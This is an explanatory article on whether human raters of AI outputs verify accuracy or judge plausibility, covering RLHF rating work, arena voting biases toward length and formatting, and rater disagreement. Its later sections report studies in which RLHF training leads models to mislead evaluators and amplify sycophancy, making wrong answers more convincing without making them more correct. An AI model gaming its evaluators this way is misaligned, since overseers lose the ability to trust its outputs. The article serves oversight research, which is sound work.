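# Do Human Evaluators of AI Outputs Check Accuracy or Judge Plausibility?

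## What is the difference between checking an answer and finding it plausible?

Human evaluators of AI judge what a system produces, such as a chatbot's answer, a summary or a piece of code. Developers use these judgements to train and compare models, and organisations that use AI rely on people to stop its mistakes. An evaluator (a paid rater, an expert reviewer or a participant in an experiment) can check a claim by testing it against something outside the output, such as a source, a calculation or a test run. Alternatively, they can judge whether the output is plausible, based on its fluency, confidence and length and how well it fits their expectations. The two methods often lead to the same verdict because many fluent answers are also right, but they lead to different verdicts when an error looks like a correct answer.

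### Who evaluates AI outputs, and what for

Many ratings are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people score highly. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, describe its three steps in an OpenAI project on summarising text. First, people chose the better summary from each pair of machine-written ones. The researchers then trained a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. Finally, they trained the summarising model to write summaries that the reward model scored highly. The evaluators take part only in the first step, but if they favour confident prose, the reward model can learn to score confidence as quality.

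Developers ask people to compare answers because most people can pick the better of two, whereas asking them to write ideal answers at scale would be too expensive and demanding, according to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025). Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes preference data as a "proxy signal" used in place of one.

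Human evaluation of AI outputs is done on a large scale, mostly out of public view. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) describes hundreds of contractors who read real conversations with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. A contractor reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques a set of candidate replies. Under the instructions, replies should "provide helpful and accurate assistance" in a style that is clear, natural and suitably warm. Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, told Cox that it uses human review too. A task like this produces a preference rating, a judgement of which output is better overall. Accuracy is one of several considerations, so a reply can be preferred for its warmth.

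In a factuality rating, the evaluator answers the narrower question of whether a claim is true. OpenAI's summarisation project also collected these ratings. Fifteen trained raters scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 on factual accuracy, meaning how far the article supported the statements in the summary, and separately scored coherence, coverage and overall quality. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish found that when two people rated the same summary, their accuracy scores matched exactly 68.5% of the time. This agreement is less reassuring because most raters' scores cluster at 7. The summaries may have deserved those scores, or the raters may have been unable to tell the levels apart. Two people who both skimmed a summary and gave it a 7 would also count as agreeing.

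Checking answers from capable models is also harder because the evaluator may know less than the model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gives the example of a model that writes code for people who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods meant to let people supervise AI systems on tasks they could not reliably judge unaided. *Cognitive Science*, part of AISI's research agenda, proposes reducing a hard judgement to easier ones that people can make. For instance, a second AI system might assist the rater, or two strong models might argue opposite sides while a person decides which one won.

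### One sentence, two verdicts

In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). None searched the web. ChatGPT answered that Kalai completed it in 2002 at Carnegie Mellon University, under the title "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning".

An evaluator who judges this sentence by its wording accepts it, probably within seconds, because nothing in the wording reveals the error. The sentence gives a year, a university and a quoted title that sounds like a computer science thesis. Someone who knows the field might be even more impressed, because parts of the answer are right. Kalai did study at Carnegie Mellon and did write about on-line problems in machine learning.

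A second evaluator looks up the thesis. The title page gives the title *Probabilistic and On-line Methods in Machine Learning*, Kalai's name, the date 16 May 2001 and the report number CMU-CS-01-132. The sentence has both the title and the year wrong, so this evaluator rejects it. In an experiment, researchers would use the title page to set the gold label, the verdict they treat as true when scoring an evaluator's answer.

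An easier test is to ask another chatbot. DeepSeek placed the dissertation at Harvard in 2005, Llama placed it at MIT in 2007, and each gave a different title. Since the three answers were incompatible, at least two had to be wrong. In fact all three were wrong, but comparing them could not show that.

Checking an answer against an inaccurate source can lead an evaluator to reject a true answer. Microsoft's website lists a thesis with the same report number, year and subject as Kalai's *Better Computers for Better People* (2001), but with a different title. An evaluator who checked only that page would correctly reject ChatGPT's sentence, but would also reject the title printed on the thesis itself.

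Kalai and colleagues define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods and argue that models produce them partly because the usual tests reward guessing over answering "I don't know". If they are right, the errors that reach an evaluator will often be hard to catch by reading alone.

### Three reasons for missing an error

Suppose an evaluator accepted ChatGPT's sentence. They may simply not have looked. Inattention and low effort are the obvious explanations, though sometimes the employer has asked for no more. In 2023 Google told contractors who rated its chatbot Bard to grade some answers from what they already knew or from a quick web search, adding: "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." Some had as little as three minutes for a task, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*. A Google rater whose interview with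 the Guardian appears in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) described dozens of tasks a day at ten minutes each. Other evaluators have plainly given up. In Cox's *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026), contractors describe colleagues who lost their jobs for handing the work to a chatbot, and one person who has rated for several AI companies admits to choosing at random, or to picking the worst output on purpose. (Deliberate sabotage is a different problem: that evaluator saw which answer was worse.)

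An evaluator may also check an answer and still be unable to tell whether it is right. Google's training documents for Bard included a task on the dose of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. A contractor without medical training can read a page about the drug carefully and still not know whether the chatbot's advice is safe. Until December 2024, raters of Gemini, Bard's successor, could skip prompts far outside their expertise. Google then reportedly told the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic to end that option (Engadget, *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*).

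Third, the evaluator may have leaned towards the answer they preferred. Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence to reach a conclusion one wants for reasons other than its truth. For example, a supporter of a tax cut who is rating an AI summary may accept a weak source for its claim that the cut paid for itself. Confirmation bias is similar, but people favour evidence for what they already believe even when they would be glad to learn otherwise. Psychologists have tried to measure inattention, lack of skill and motive separately in experiments on false news. Separating them matters because they have different remedies. Time and money might cure inattention, but a motivated evaluator might use the extra time to look for more weak evidence for the conclusion they want.

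Most studies record only an evaluator's verdict, so they rarely show where the evaluation went wrong. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) recorded the steps in *Looks Fine to Me*. Their 36 participants completed Python programming tasks with an AI coding agent, and in some tasks the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied automatic tests did not expose. One program was meant to total a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

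In the study, participants made 71 attempts at tasks with a hidden defect. In six, they relied on the supplied tests alone. In 23, they made only generic checks, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to "check" its own work. In five, they tested for a sensible risk, but the wrong one, and in another five they produced output that exposed the defect but misread it. In four, they recognised the defect, but it was still in the code at the end. The other 28 attempts, about 39%, succeeded. Confidence was a poor guide to success, as participants rated theirs at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 failures.

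So almost everyone looked, but most still failed. The setting probably made participants more likely to look, since they wore eye-tracking glasses in a laboratory and the instructions warned them that the supplied tests covered only basic functions. The 23 generic checks are also hard to classify. Asking an agent to check itself takes little effort, so a more motivated participant might have thought of the refund, but they might also have tried for an hour without thinking of it.

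### A simple model of effort and skill

A small piece of arithmetic helps to keep effort and skill apart. It is an illustration, with invented numbers. Let *c* be the chance that an evaluator checks a wrong output, *d* the chance of spotting the error when checking, and *g* the chance of rejecting the output on looks alone. Evaluators then reject wrong outputs at the rate

*cd* + (1 − *c*)*g*

The first term covers the outputs that evaluators check, and the second covers the rest. Subtracting their sum from 1 gives the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accept as correct. Suppose that evaluators catch one error in five from appearance alone, so *g* = 0.2, and that bonuses or reminders raise the share of outputs they check from 30% to 80%.

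| | Evaluators check 30% | Evaluators check 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Checking usually works (*d* = 0.7) | 35% of wrong outputs rejected | 60% rejected |
| Checking seldom works (*d* = 0.25) | 21.5% rejected | 24% rejected |

In the top row, the campaign raises the result from 0.35 (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.2) to 0.60 (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2). In the bottom row, the same increase in checking adds only 2.5 percentage points. The gain from more checking depends on the gap between *d* and *g*, which measures how much better a check is than a glance. If *d* falls below *g*, checking does harm. For example, after a weak test passes, a programmer may accept code that they would have rejected on sight.

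Better tools or training help more when evaluators check often, just as checking more often helps more when evaluators are good at spotting errors. In the table, raising *d* from 0.25 to 0.7 adds 36 points among evaluators who check 80% of the time, but only 13.5 points among those who check 30% of the time.

An organisation cannot tell from a single rejection rate whether its evaluators check too rarely or check badly. The 24% in the bottom right corner comes from evaluators who check most outputs to little effect. Evaluators who are good at checking (*d* = 0.7) but check only 8% of outputs would also reject 24%. To tell the two groups apart, a researcher has to observe the checking itself or change one factor while holding the other constant.

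The formula resembles the standard model of multiple-choice questions in educational testing, which Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) set out in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*. In that model, a candidate either knows the answer or guesses and is sometimes lucky. The evaluator's formula takes the same form when *d* is 1, meaning that every check succeeds, with *g* in place of the chance of a lucky guess. The formula needs *d* because checking an answer, unlike knowing the answer to a multiple-choice question, does not guarantee that the evaluator gets it right.

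Motivated reasoning would give the existing variables different values for welcome and unwelcome outputs, so it does not need a variable of its own. The tax-cut supporter sees less wrong at first glance with claims they agree with, is less likely to check them, and interprets the results of any check more favorably.

### What the model leaves out

Treating effort and skill as separate is a simplification. A person who tries harder may check better as well as more often, by opening a second source or thinking of the refund case, and then *c* and *d* rise together. Checking can also improve without becoming more frequent. Dissanayake and colleagues ran their tasks in two rounds and showed participants their results in between. The share of attempts with some additional check barely changed, from 91.7% to 91.4%, while the share of defects fixed rose from 27.8% to 51.4%. Among attempts that included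 a check, the success rate rose from roughly 30% to 56%, though practice may explain part of the improvement.

Success also varied widely by task in the same study, from 8% on the hardest to 75% on the easiest. If evaluators check the easy cases and accept the hard ones without checking, multiplying an average *c* by an average *d* will understate how many errors their checks catch. If they check only the hard cases, it will overstate the number.

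The larger omission is that the formula covers only wrong outputs. An evaluator who rejects everything catches every error but is useless. After the first round, one participant in Dissanayake and colleagues' study began to suspect a trap in the questions and checked more thoroughly. Such suspicion can improve a person's checking or just make them quicker to find fault. To tell which, we need to see how often they also fault correct work.

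Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick a signal out of noise, separates these possibilities. Sensitivity is how well the evaluator distinguishes wrong outputs from correct ones. The response threshold, or criterion, is how much evidence of a problem the evaluator wants before rejecting. Accuracy can change through either, a point made in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) about AI models that oversee other models, and it holds for people as well. The usual measure of sensitivity is

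z(share of wrong outputs rejected) − z(share of correct outputs rejected)

where z turns a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. Go back to the invented campaign that raised rejection of wrong outputs from 35% to 60%. If evaluators wrongly rejected 7% of correct outputs both before and after, their sensitivity rose from about 1.1 to 1.7, a real improvement. If wrongful rejections climbed from 7% to 20% over the same period, sensitivity stayed at 1.1. The evaluators had become more suspicious and no more discerning.

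Whether that suspicion helps depends on how many of the outputs are wrong. When half are wrong, it raises the share of correct verdicts from 64% to 70%, but when one in ten is wrong, it lowers the share from about 87% to 78%, because there are many more good outputs to reject by mistake. A study that reported only the errors caught would show the same benefit in both cases, so studies need to report good outputs wrongly rejected as well as errors missed.

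Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed this framework for people who supervise AI. They extended it from inaccurate outputs to unfair ones, where somebody must choose a standard of fairness before anyone can count hits and misses. An overall score can hide a change in the threshold. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that designers who measure accuracy, or agreement with the AI, may never notice that their interface has changed how much evidence people demand.

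Differences between evaluators can be large enough to change which model ranks first. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish estimated the harshness of each of the fifteen summary raters and found that three tended to be severe and three were consistently lenient. On raw scores, a model trained without human feedback had the highest average of the machine summarisers. After the researchers corrected for rater harshness, two RLHF models scored higher than both that model and the human-written summaries. Because the correction compares raters with one another, it could not have corrected for a plausible mistake that all fifteen missed.

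### The problem of systematic human error

AISI calls the wider problem "systematic human error". It starts from the premise that current AI models depend on human judgements in training, and that the judges have limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots. Random errors partly cancel out over many ratings, but systematic errors persist, and training can build them into the model.

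AISI considers a model that knows more about its task than the people rating its outputs. The quality of an output can be known in principle, even if it is not apparent at the time. The raters may have help from other AI systems, but these are also less expert than the model, and the resulting judgements are used to train it. AISI is assuming the case in the bottom row of the table above, where unaided checking seldom works, and asking how to get the model to behave well anyway.

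The Alignment Project, an international fund of more than £15 million, has invited researchers to apply for money to study several practical questions. Should developers give more weight to ratings that evaluators feel sure of? Does it help to pool several people's verdicts, or to let them talk first? Does giving evaluators more time to reflect improve the training signal enough to make up for the smaller number of ratings? Do people with an AI assistant ignore it, or follow it without question? AISI also notes that lay people can sometimes judge whether a human expert is trustworthy from tone, confidence or crispness, without understanding the subject, and asks whether AI models show similar signs.

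## Do ordinary quality ratings track factual accuracy?

Evaluators who rate how good an output is decide for themselves how much accuracy should count. Errors lower their ratings, but in experiments from 2023, errors often lowered ratings less than a refusal or a short answer did. The evaluators may have missed the errors, or they may have noticed them and still found the answer worth having, which is reasonable for a long, helpful answer with one wrong date. Ratings alone can't distinguish these explanations, so telling them apart depends largely on the few studies in which evaluators were asked about accuracy directly.

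### Two experiments from 2023

For *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowd workers check 900 texts, most of them written by language models, for ten kinds of error, such as a false statement, a repetition or a refusal to answer a reasonable request. A second group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it the most. Factual errors lowered it much less, as did misstatements of material in the prompt, such as a summary that changed what the article said.

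These estimates depend on how accurately the first group marked errors. Random marking mistakes would make the effect of factual errors on quality ratings look smaller than it is, while a habit of marking only glaring errors would make it look larger. The workers also agreed less about factual errors than about refusals (0.64 against 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement).

A second experiment tested the marks themselves. The researchers gave the models a hidden instruction to answer either in a cautious, uncertain way or "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". Crowd workers again marked the errors, and the three authors annotated a subset of 300 outputs to estimate the true rate. Leaving out refusals, the two groups found factual errors in these shares of outputs:

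| Tone of the output | Crowd workers | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As outputs became more assertive, the authors found more errors and the crowd workers found fewer. If the authors' subset was typical, the crowd workers caught at most one in eleven errors in the assertive outputs, a false acceptance rate above 90%, even if every output they marked as wrong really was.

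The authors' figures are rough. They spread 300 outputs over five styles, or about 60 each (two more instructions varied the complexity of the language). They also acknowledge that they were not strictly unbiased. The instructions changed more than tone, since cautious outputs tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong. That would explain why the authors found fewer errors in them, but not why the crowd workers found more.

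The workers were answering a yes-or-no question about whether the output was factually incorrect, so an output's usefulness cannot justify these missed errors. Their general impression of an output may have influenced their answers. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included outputs that belonged to a different prompt. The workers correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked them as factually wrong more often, even though they had instructions to judge the facts regardless of the request.

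Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, planted the errors themselves, so they did not need anyone to find them. They had GPT-4 write twelve versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, then corrected the results by hand. The versions covered six kinds of answer, each written at about 100 words and at about 50. One kind was correct, three had factual errors (one minor, several minor or several major), and two had sound facts but poor spelling or grammar.

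The minor errors were mostly invented names and wrong numbers. The major ones could be absurd, such as one answer's advice to cope with stress by drinking ten cups of coffee a day and doing "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

The evaluators saw two versions side by side and chose the better one or declared a tie. They were 377 crowd workers, who had to wait 20 seconds before submitting, and 20 "experts", meaning people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country. The experts judged only 200 of the 5,280 pairs. The AI models GPT-4 and Claude-1 also judged pairs.

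Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo scores, which chess organisations use to rank players. After each contest the winner gains points and the loser gives them up, and an unexpected win moves more points than an expected one. The gap between two scores predicts the result of the next contest. If *A* and *B* have scores *R*ₐ and *R*ᵦ, the expected result for *A* is

1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ᵦ − *R*ₐ)/400))

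where a win counts as 1 and a tie as a half. Equal scores predict 0.5, and a lead of 400 points predicts about 0.91, or odds of ten to one. Every version started at 1000.

| Version of the answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| One minor error, long | 1074 | 1137 | 1415 | 1265 |
| Several minor errors, long | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
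| Several major errors, long | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Correct but ungrammatical, long | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |
| Correct, short | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |

Crowd workers rated the correct long answer 66 points above the one with several major errors, which predicts an expected score of only 0.59 when the two are compared. Experts rated it 270 points higher, which predicts 0.83. Among crowd workers, halving the length of a correct answer lowered its rating by 121 points, nearly twice the drop for several major errors. Experts penalized the errors more, with a drop of 270 points compared with 133 for halving the length. Careless clicking could explain the narrow spread of the crowd workers' scores, because random choices pull every version towards 1000, but it does not so easily explain why they penalized brevity more than major errors.

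### Was it a fair trade?

A hundred words of advice with a few invented names may help a reader more than fifty correct words, so the crowd workers may have been trading accuracy for usefulness. The scores above don't rule this out. Wu and Aji therefore repeated the comparison with separate questions on accuracy, helpfulness and language.

The crowd workers gave the long answer with several minor errors an accuracy score of 1036, below the correct long answer (1056) but above the correct short one (963). Even the experts gave the long answer with one minor error a higher accuracy score (1090) than the correct short answer (1040), although a gap of that size may be chance if they again judged few pairs. Some evaluators may have counted completeness as accuracy. They probably weren't deliberately trading accuracy for detail, since they could reward the extra detail when rating helpfulness.

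The separate accuracy question here and the yes-or-no question in Hosking and colleagues' study both count against the fair-trade reading. In both studies, the evaluators seem not to have noticed most of the errors, or not to have acted on them. Nobody needs expertise or a search engine to doubt the claim in Wu and Aji's study that ten cups of coffee cure stress, so the crowd workers' near-indifference to such major errors looks more like inattention than lack of skill. But they would have needed a search to discover that a meditation teacher was invented.

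### Length, style and citations in public arenas

More recent evidence comes mostly from public arenas, websites where anyone can compare AI models. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how Chatbot Arena, the best known, collects votes. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site then reveals the names and uses the votes to rank the models. Visitors can check the answers, but nobody asks them to.

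Longer and more heavily formatted answers tend to win these votes. In *RSI Arena* (2026), which compared ten AI models, the longer answer won 72% of 999 decisive votes. Bulleted lists and bold text had more weight than length in the statistical model of the votes.

A raw figure like 72% doesn't separate length from model quality, because better models may also write longer answers. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) partly separated the two in *What Wins a Vote?*, using 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, an arena that the French government runs. Before they controlled for which model wrote each answer, a one-standard-deviation increase in bold text was associated with 29% higher odds of winning. After they controlled for the model, length and other features of style, the figure fell to 11%, enough to turn an even contest into roughly 53 to 47. The corresponding figure was 8% for length and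 17% for varied vocabulary, the largest stable association.

If the remaining preference for style were only a bias, removing it should bring the arena's ranking closer to tests of capability that do not rely on people's preferences. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted for all the features of style, 36 of 116 models moved by at least ten places, but the ranking's correlation with a broad capability index from the research group Epoch AI fell from 0.72 to 0.64. Adjusting for formatting alone left the correlation almost unchanged at 0.70. Better models may organise their answers better, in which case the adjustment removes some real quality. Zilinskas and colleagues point out that only an experiment that varies the presentation and keeps the content fixed could settle whether the preference is a bias.

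The unadjusted correlation of 0.72 counts in the voters' favour, because it shows that as a group they tend to prefer more capable models. They could still miss the error in any particular answer, since a more capable model usually writes better as well as making fewer errors.

Evaluators do not always prefer longer replies. In *SocialArena* (2026), a test of social skill in AI role-play, annotators preferred the longer reply in just 51% of comparisons. They followed detailed criteria and had to justify every choice, which may have kept them focused on content. The replies were also short and had little formatting, so the result may instead be due to the task.

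Citations make it easier for evaluators to check an answer's accuracy. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes on answers from models that search the web and cite what they find. Answers with more citations tended to win. For about 800 conversations, the researchers used a language model to read each cited page and decide whether it supported the accompanying claim, was irrelevant to it or contradicted it. Supporting citations were associated with winning (a coefficient of 0.29), and irrelevant ones were associated with it almost as strongly (0.27). Contradicting citations had no significant association with winning.

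This does not establish that irrelevant citations raise ratings. Answers that contain more of them may be better in other ways, and Miroyan and colleagues call their analysis purely correlational. An irrelevant citation can also accompany a true claim, and a voter who already knows the claim is true loses little by ignoring the citation. Still, if many voters had opened the links and marked down answers with irrelevant citations, the two figures would very likely differ by more than 0.29 and 0.27 do.

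Other results in the same study are more favourable to the voters. On simple factual questions, the preference for length was less than half as strong as overall, which suggests that people wanted detail where it was useful. The researchers also entered a Google model in the ordinary arena, with and without web search, and hid its citations. The two versions did about equally well across all 544 contests, but voters preferred the version with search on factual questions. Since the citations were hidden, voters were responding to something else, possibly accuracy. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that searched answers usually provide precise data, dates and names. But readers can appreciate such details without checking them, and ChatGPT's false account of Kalai's thesis also included a date and a university.

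Votes do not come with reasons, but Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, collected written comments as well as scores on answers from four chatbots. Their evaluators treated dense answers with many references as better, whether or not the references were credible or relevant. In the last round, some prompts asked about things that do not exist, such as a "UNESCO Charter on AI Education". Google's Gemini correctly replied that there was no such charter, then listed changes anyway, and no evaluator objected. When a chatbot planned a train journey without giving a timetable, one evaluator gave it the lowest score for relevance, another gave it a middling score for the same fault, and the third gave it the top score without comment.

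The study had only three evaluators, all members of the research team, so it can't show how common such habits are. But the evaluators were academics who study communication technology, and they knew the experiment's purpose, which suggests that such knowledge is weak protection against these habits.

### Ratings that follow expectations

Outside the arenas, people usually know which model they are using. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of that knowledge. Each of the 162 participants read a page introducing an AI model and then worked with a model on three tasks: recreating an image, writing a message to a recruiter and inventing funny acronyms. A third of them used the model described, another third used a weaker one (for example, GPT-3.5 presented as GPT-5), and the rest used a stronger one.

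Before using the model, participants given a flattering description of it rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, while those given a modest description rated it at 4.79. The gap was smaller after they used the model, but it remained. The quality of their work depended on which model they actually used, and the description had no clear effect.

The researchers then tested what predicted the change in people's impressions of the model. The score of the finished work predicted almost none of it, with standardised coefficients of −0.01 for usefulness and ease of use and 0.11 for intelligence. Whether the model had met people's expectations predicted much more (0.47 and 0.50), as did changes in their confidence in working with it (0.47 and 0.36).

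The contrast is probably somewhat overstated. GPT-5 scored the finished work, and its scores correlated with those of human raters at only about 0.30, though the raters correlated no better with one another. A measure that noisy can hide a real relationship. "Did it meet your expectations?" is also close in meaning to "has your opinion of it gone up?", although the researchers asked the two questions at different times and on different scales. Nothing in the three tasks was true or false, so the experiment shows that user ratings can diverge from quality but doesn't test whether they diverge from accuracy.

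Morabito and colleagues extend their finding to the votes behind public leaderboards. That seems to go too far, since arenas hide the models' names until after the vote. The researchers themselves recommend hiding the model's identity or measuring what people expected of it. The finding applies more directly to satisfaction surveys and to the ratings that companies collect inside their own products.

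### Unstable ratings and divided experts

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) dispute the assumption made so far that evaluators have a view and that their ratings reflect it. They searched PRISM, a public collection of ratings of chatbot replies, for pairs of nearly identical exchanges rated by the same person. In 136 of the 683 pairs (20%), the two ratings were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

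Ghafouri and colleagues call ratings like these "non-attitudes", a term from opinion research for answers that people give because someone asked. They put 25 of the 44 conflicts over identical text in this category. A greeting has no correct score, so those swings reveal little about accuracy. In a case more relevant to accuracy, a model merely repeated the user's prompt, and the same person rated that failure 47 once and 1 another time.

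Inattention may explain some of this inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues found that it persists among raters who pass attention checks, and that it varies with the subject and wording of the prompt, but passing an occasional attention check is much easier than reading carefully for an hour. Their strongest evidence that the problem goes beyond random noise comes from PluriHarms, a collection in which people rated how harmful various requests were. The less consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent ones, so averaging everyone's scores would not cancel out the difference.

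Experts can be consistent and still disagree with each other. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI answers to invented mental health prompts. The psychiatrists trained together for 90 minutes and used a detailed scoring guide. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which estimates the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across eight qualities, and anything under 0.40 usually counts as poor. For correctness, which the guide defined as conformity with clinical evidence, it was 0.20.

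The measure falls when the answers are similar in quality, and here the psychiatrists' scores typically lay about half a point from their average on a five-point scale. But the psychiatrists sometimes disagreed sharply. On whether an answer made the AI's limits clear, one psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, explaining in an interview that only answers that explicitly reminded the user they were talking to an AI earned a high grade. Another was satisfied if the answer was not presented as therapy and suggested professional help.

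The two experts in that dispute were applying different standards to the same words, so more checking would not resolve it. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the experts were divided by their clinical philosophies, not by carelessness. The interviews support this well for disagreements about limits, but they explain less about disagreements over correctness, some of which the psychiatrists might have been able to settle by consulting the evidence. Until they do, a researcher who needs a gold label for such answers has three to choose from, and averaging them may produce a label that matches none of the experts' judgements.

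### Did anyone see the evaluators check?

Wu and Aji write that crowd workers "lack fact-checking", but they inferred this from the scores and did not record whether anyone opened another page. Each pair had a compulsory minimum of 20 seconds, and the experts took about two minutes per pair, which is enough time for a quick search at best.

Hosking and colleagues told the people marking errors to use Wikipedia or Google, but they did not log any searches either. Workers earned £0.60 for each pair of outputs, and the median worker made more than £13 an hour, which suggests less than three minutes a pair. They had to read the prompt (sometimes a whole news article) and both outputs, then judge each output for seven kinds of error. At that pace, a worker could look up a fact or two but could hardly check every claim.

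The arena studies have even less evidence of how carefully voters checked answers. Miroyan and colleagues published the models' searches in full but did not analyze whether voters clicked on the citations. In the Compar:IA data, bold text was associated with 16% higher odds of winning in single exchanges and 3% higher odds in longer conversations. Visitors chose whether to continue, and the number of turns does not measure how carefully they read, so this difference does not show that spending more time with a model makes people less influenced by formatting.

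Morabito and colleagues recorded behaviour in detail, including keystrokes and idle time, but their tasks gave people no facts to check. Dissanayake and colleagues' programming study remains the exception because it recorded the checks people made.

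## What happens to models trained on ratings that miss errors?

When evaluators miss errors, training on their ratings can teach a model to make errors that are harder to spot. Few researchers dispute that RLHF creates this incentive, but its strength in practice is uncertain. In the best-known experiment, wrong answers became much more convincing after training. Critics later found that most of the text needed to tell right answers from wrong ones was withheld during training.

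### How the gap enters training

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correctness, human approval and the training score. Correctness is what the developer wants. Human approval is the judgment of an evaluator, who usually has limited time. The training score usually comes from a reward model, because paying people to judge every output would cost too much.

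Suppose evaluators tend to accept wrong answers that contain a quotation, so the reward model learns to score quotations highly. The model being trained tries many answers, and each round makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If quotations are easier to add than right answers are to find, adding them will raise the score sooner. The assertive tone that hid errors from Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers could spread in the same way. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this process for answers that agree with the user.

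Evaluators can accept a larger share of errors even if the way they judge doesn't change. In an invented example, they accept 20% of clumsy errors and 80% of polished ones. If half of a model's errors are polished, the false acceptance rate is 50%. If training leaves the model wrong just as often but makes 90% of its errors polished, the rate rises to 74%. In the earlier formula, training has lowered both *d*, the chance of catching an error with a check, and *g*, the chance of catching one without a check.

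Developers may not notice that their ratings are bad. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) found that corrupting between a sixth and a third of the labels used to train reward models halved the reward signal, but hardly changed the models' accuracy on the standard test, which is to pick the preferred answer from a pair. Raters may not notice either. When Wu secretly swapped which of two texts people had said they preferred, people didn't notice 91% of the swaps.

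### The same evaluators, before and after training

Wen and colleagues tested whether training would lead models to mislead people, and not only reward models. In their reading task, a small language model (Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters) chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The passages averaged a little under 4,000 words (about 5,000 tokens). Three to five people, working without a time limit, had decided which answers counted as correct. In the programming task, another small model wrote Python solutions to hard problems. A solution counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's tests, of which there were 34 on average.

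The researchers used two reward models for the reading task. One, which they called task-specific, imitated people's verdicts on similar answers and arguments, and the other, a general model, imitated votes from Chatbot Arena.

The researchers had too few human ratings to train a reward model for programming, so they watched how their evaluators worked. The evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complex inputs such as large numbers. The researchers therefore rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests supplied with each problem. This reward correlated with human verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as people's verdicts correlated with one another (0.63). Actual correctness correlated less strongly with human verdicts (0.49).

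The evaluators were paid more for correct verdicts. The 35 readers, native English speakers hired through the freelancing site Upwork, had three minutes per question, with the passage in front of them. They earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. The ten programmers, students of computer science or electronic engineering, had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. They earned $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence and $1 for a wrong one. The researchers had started with 45 readers and 20 programmers, then dropped people who agreed blindly, worked carelessly or cheated. The evaluators didn't know whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

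After training, the models' reading answers and programs were barely more correct, but evaluators approved more of them. Approval rose by 6.0 percentage points for reading answers with the task-specific reward model, by 9.4 points with the general one, and by 14.3 points for programs.

| Training score | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after | All verdicts that were wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|
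| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The false acceptance figures cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the before and after figures are based on the same questions. In the top row, the evaluators ended up wrong more often than if they had guessed at random.

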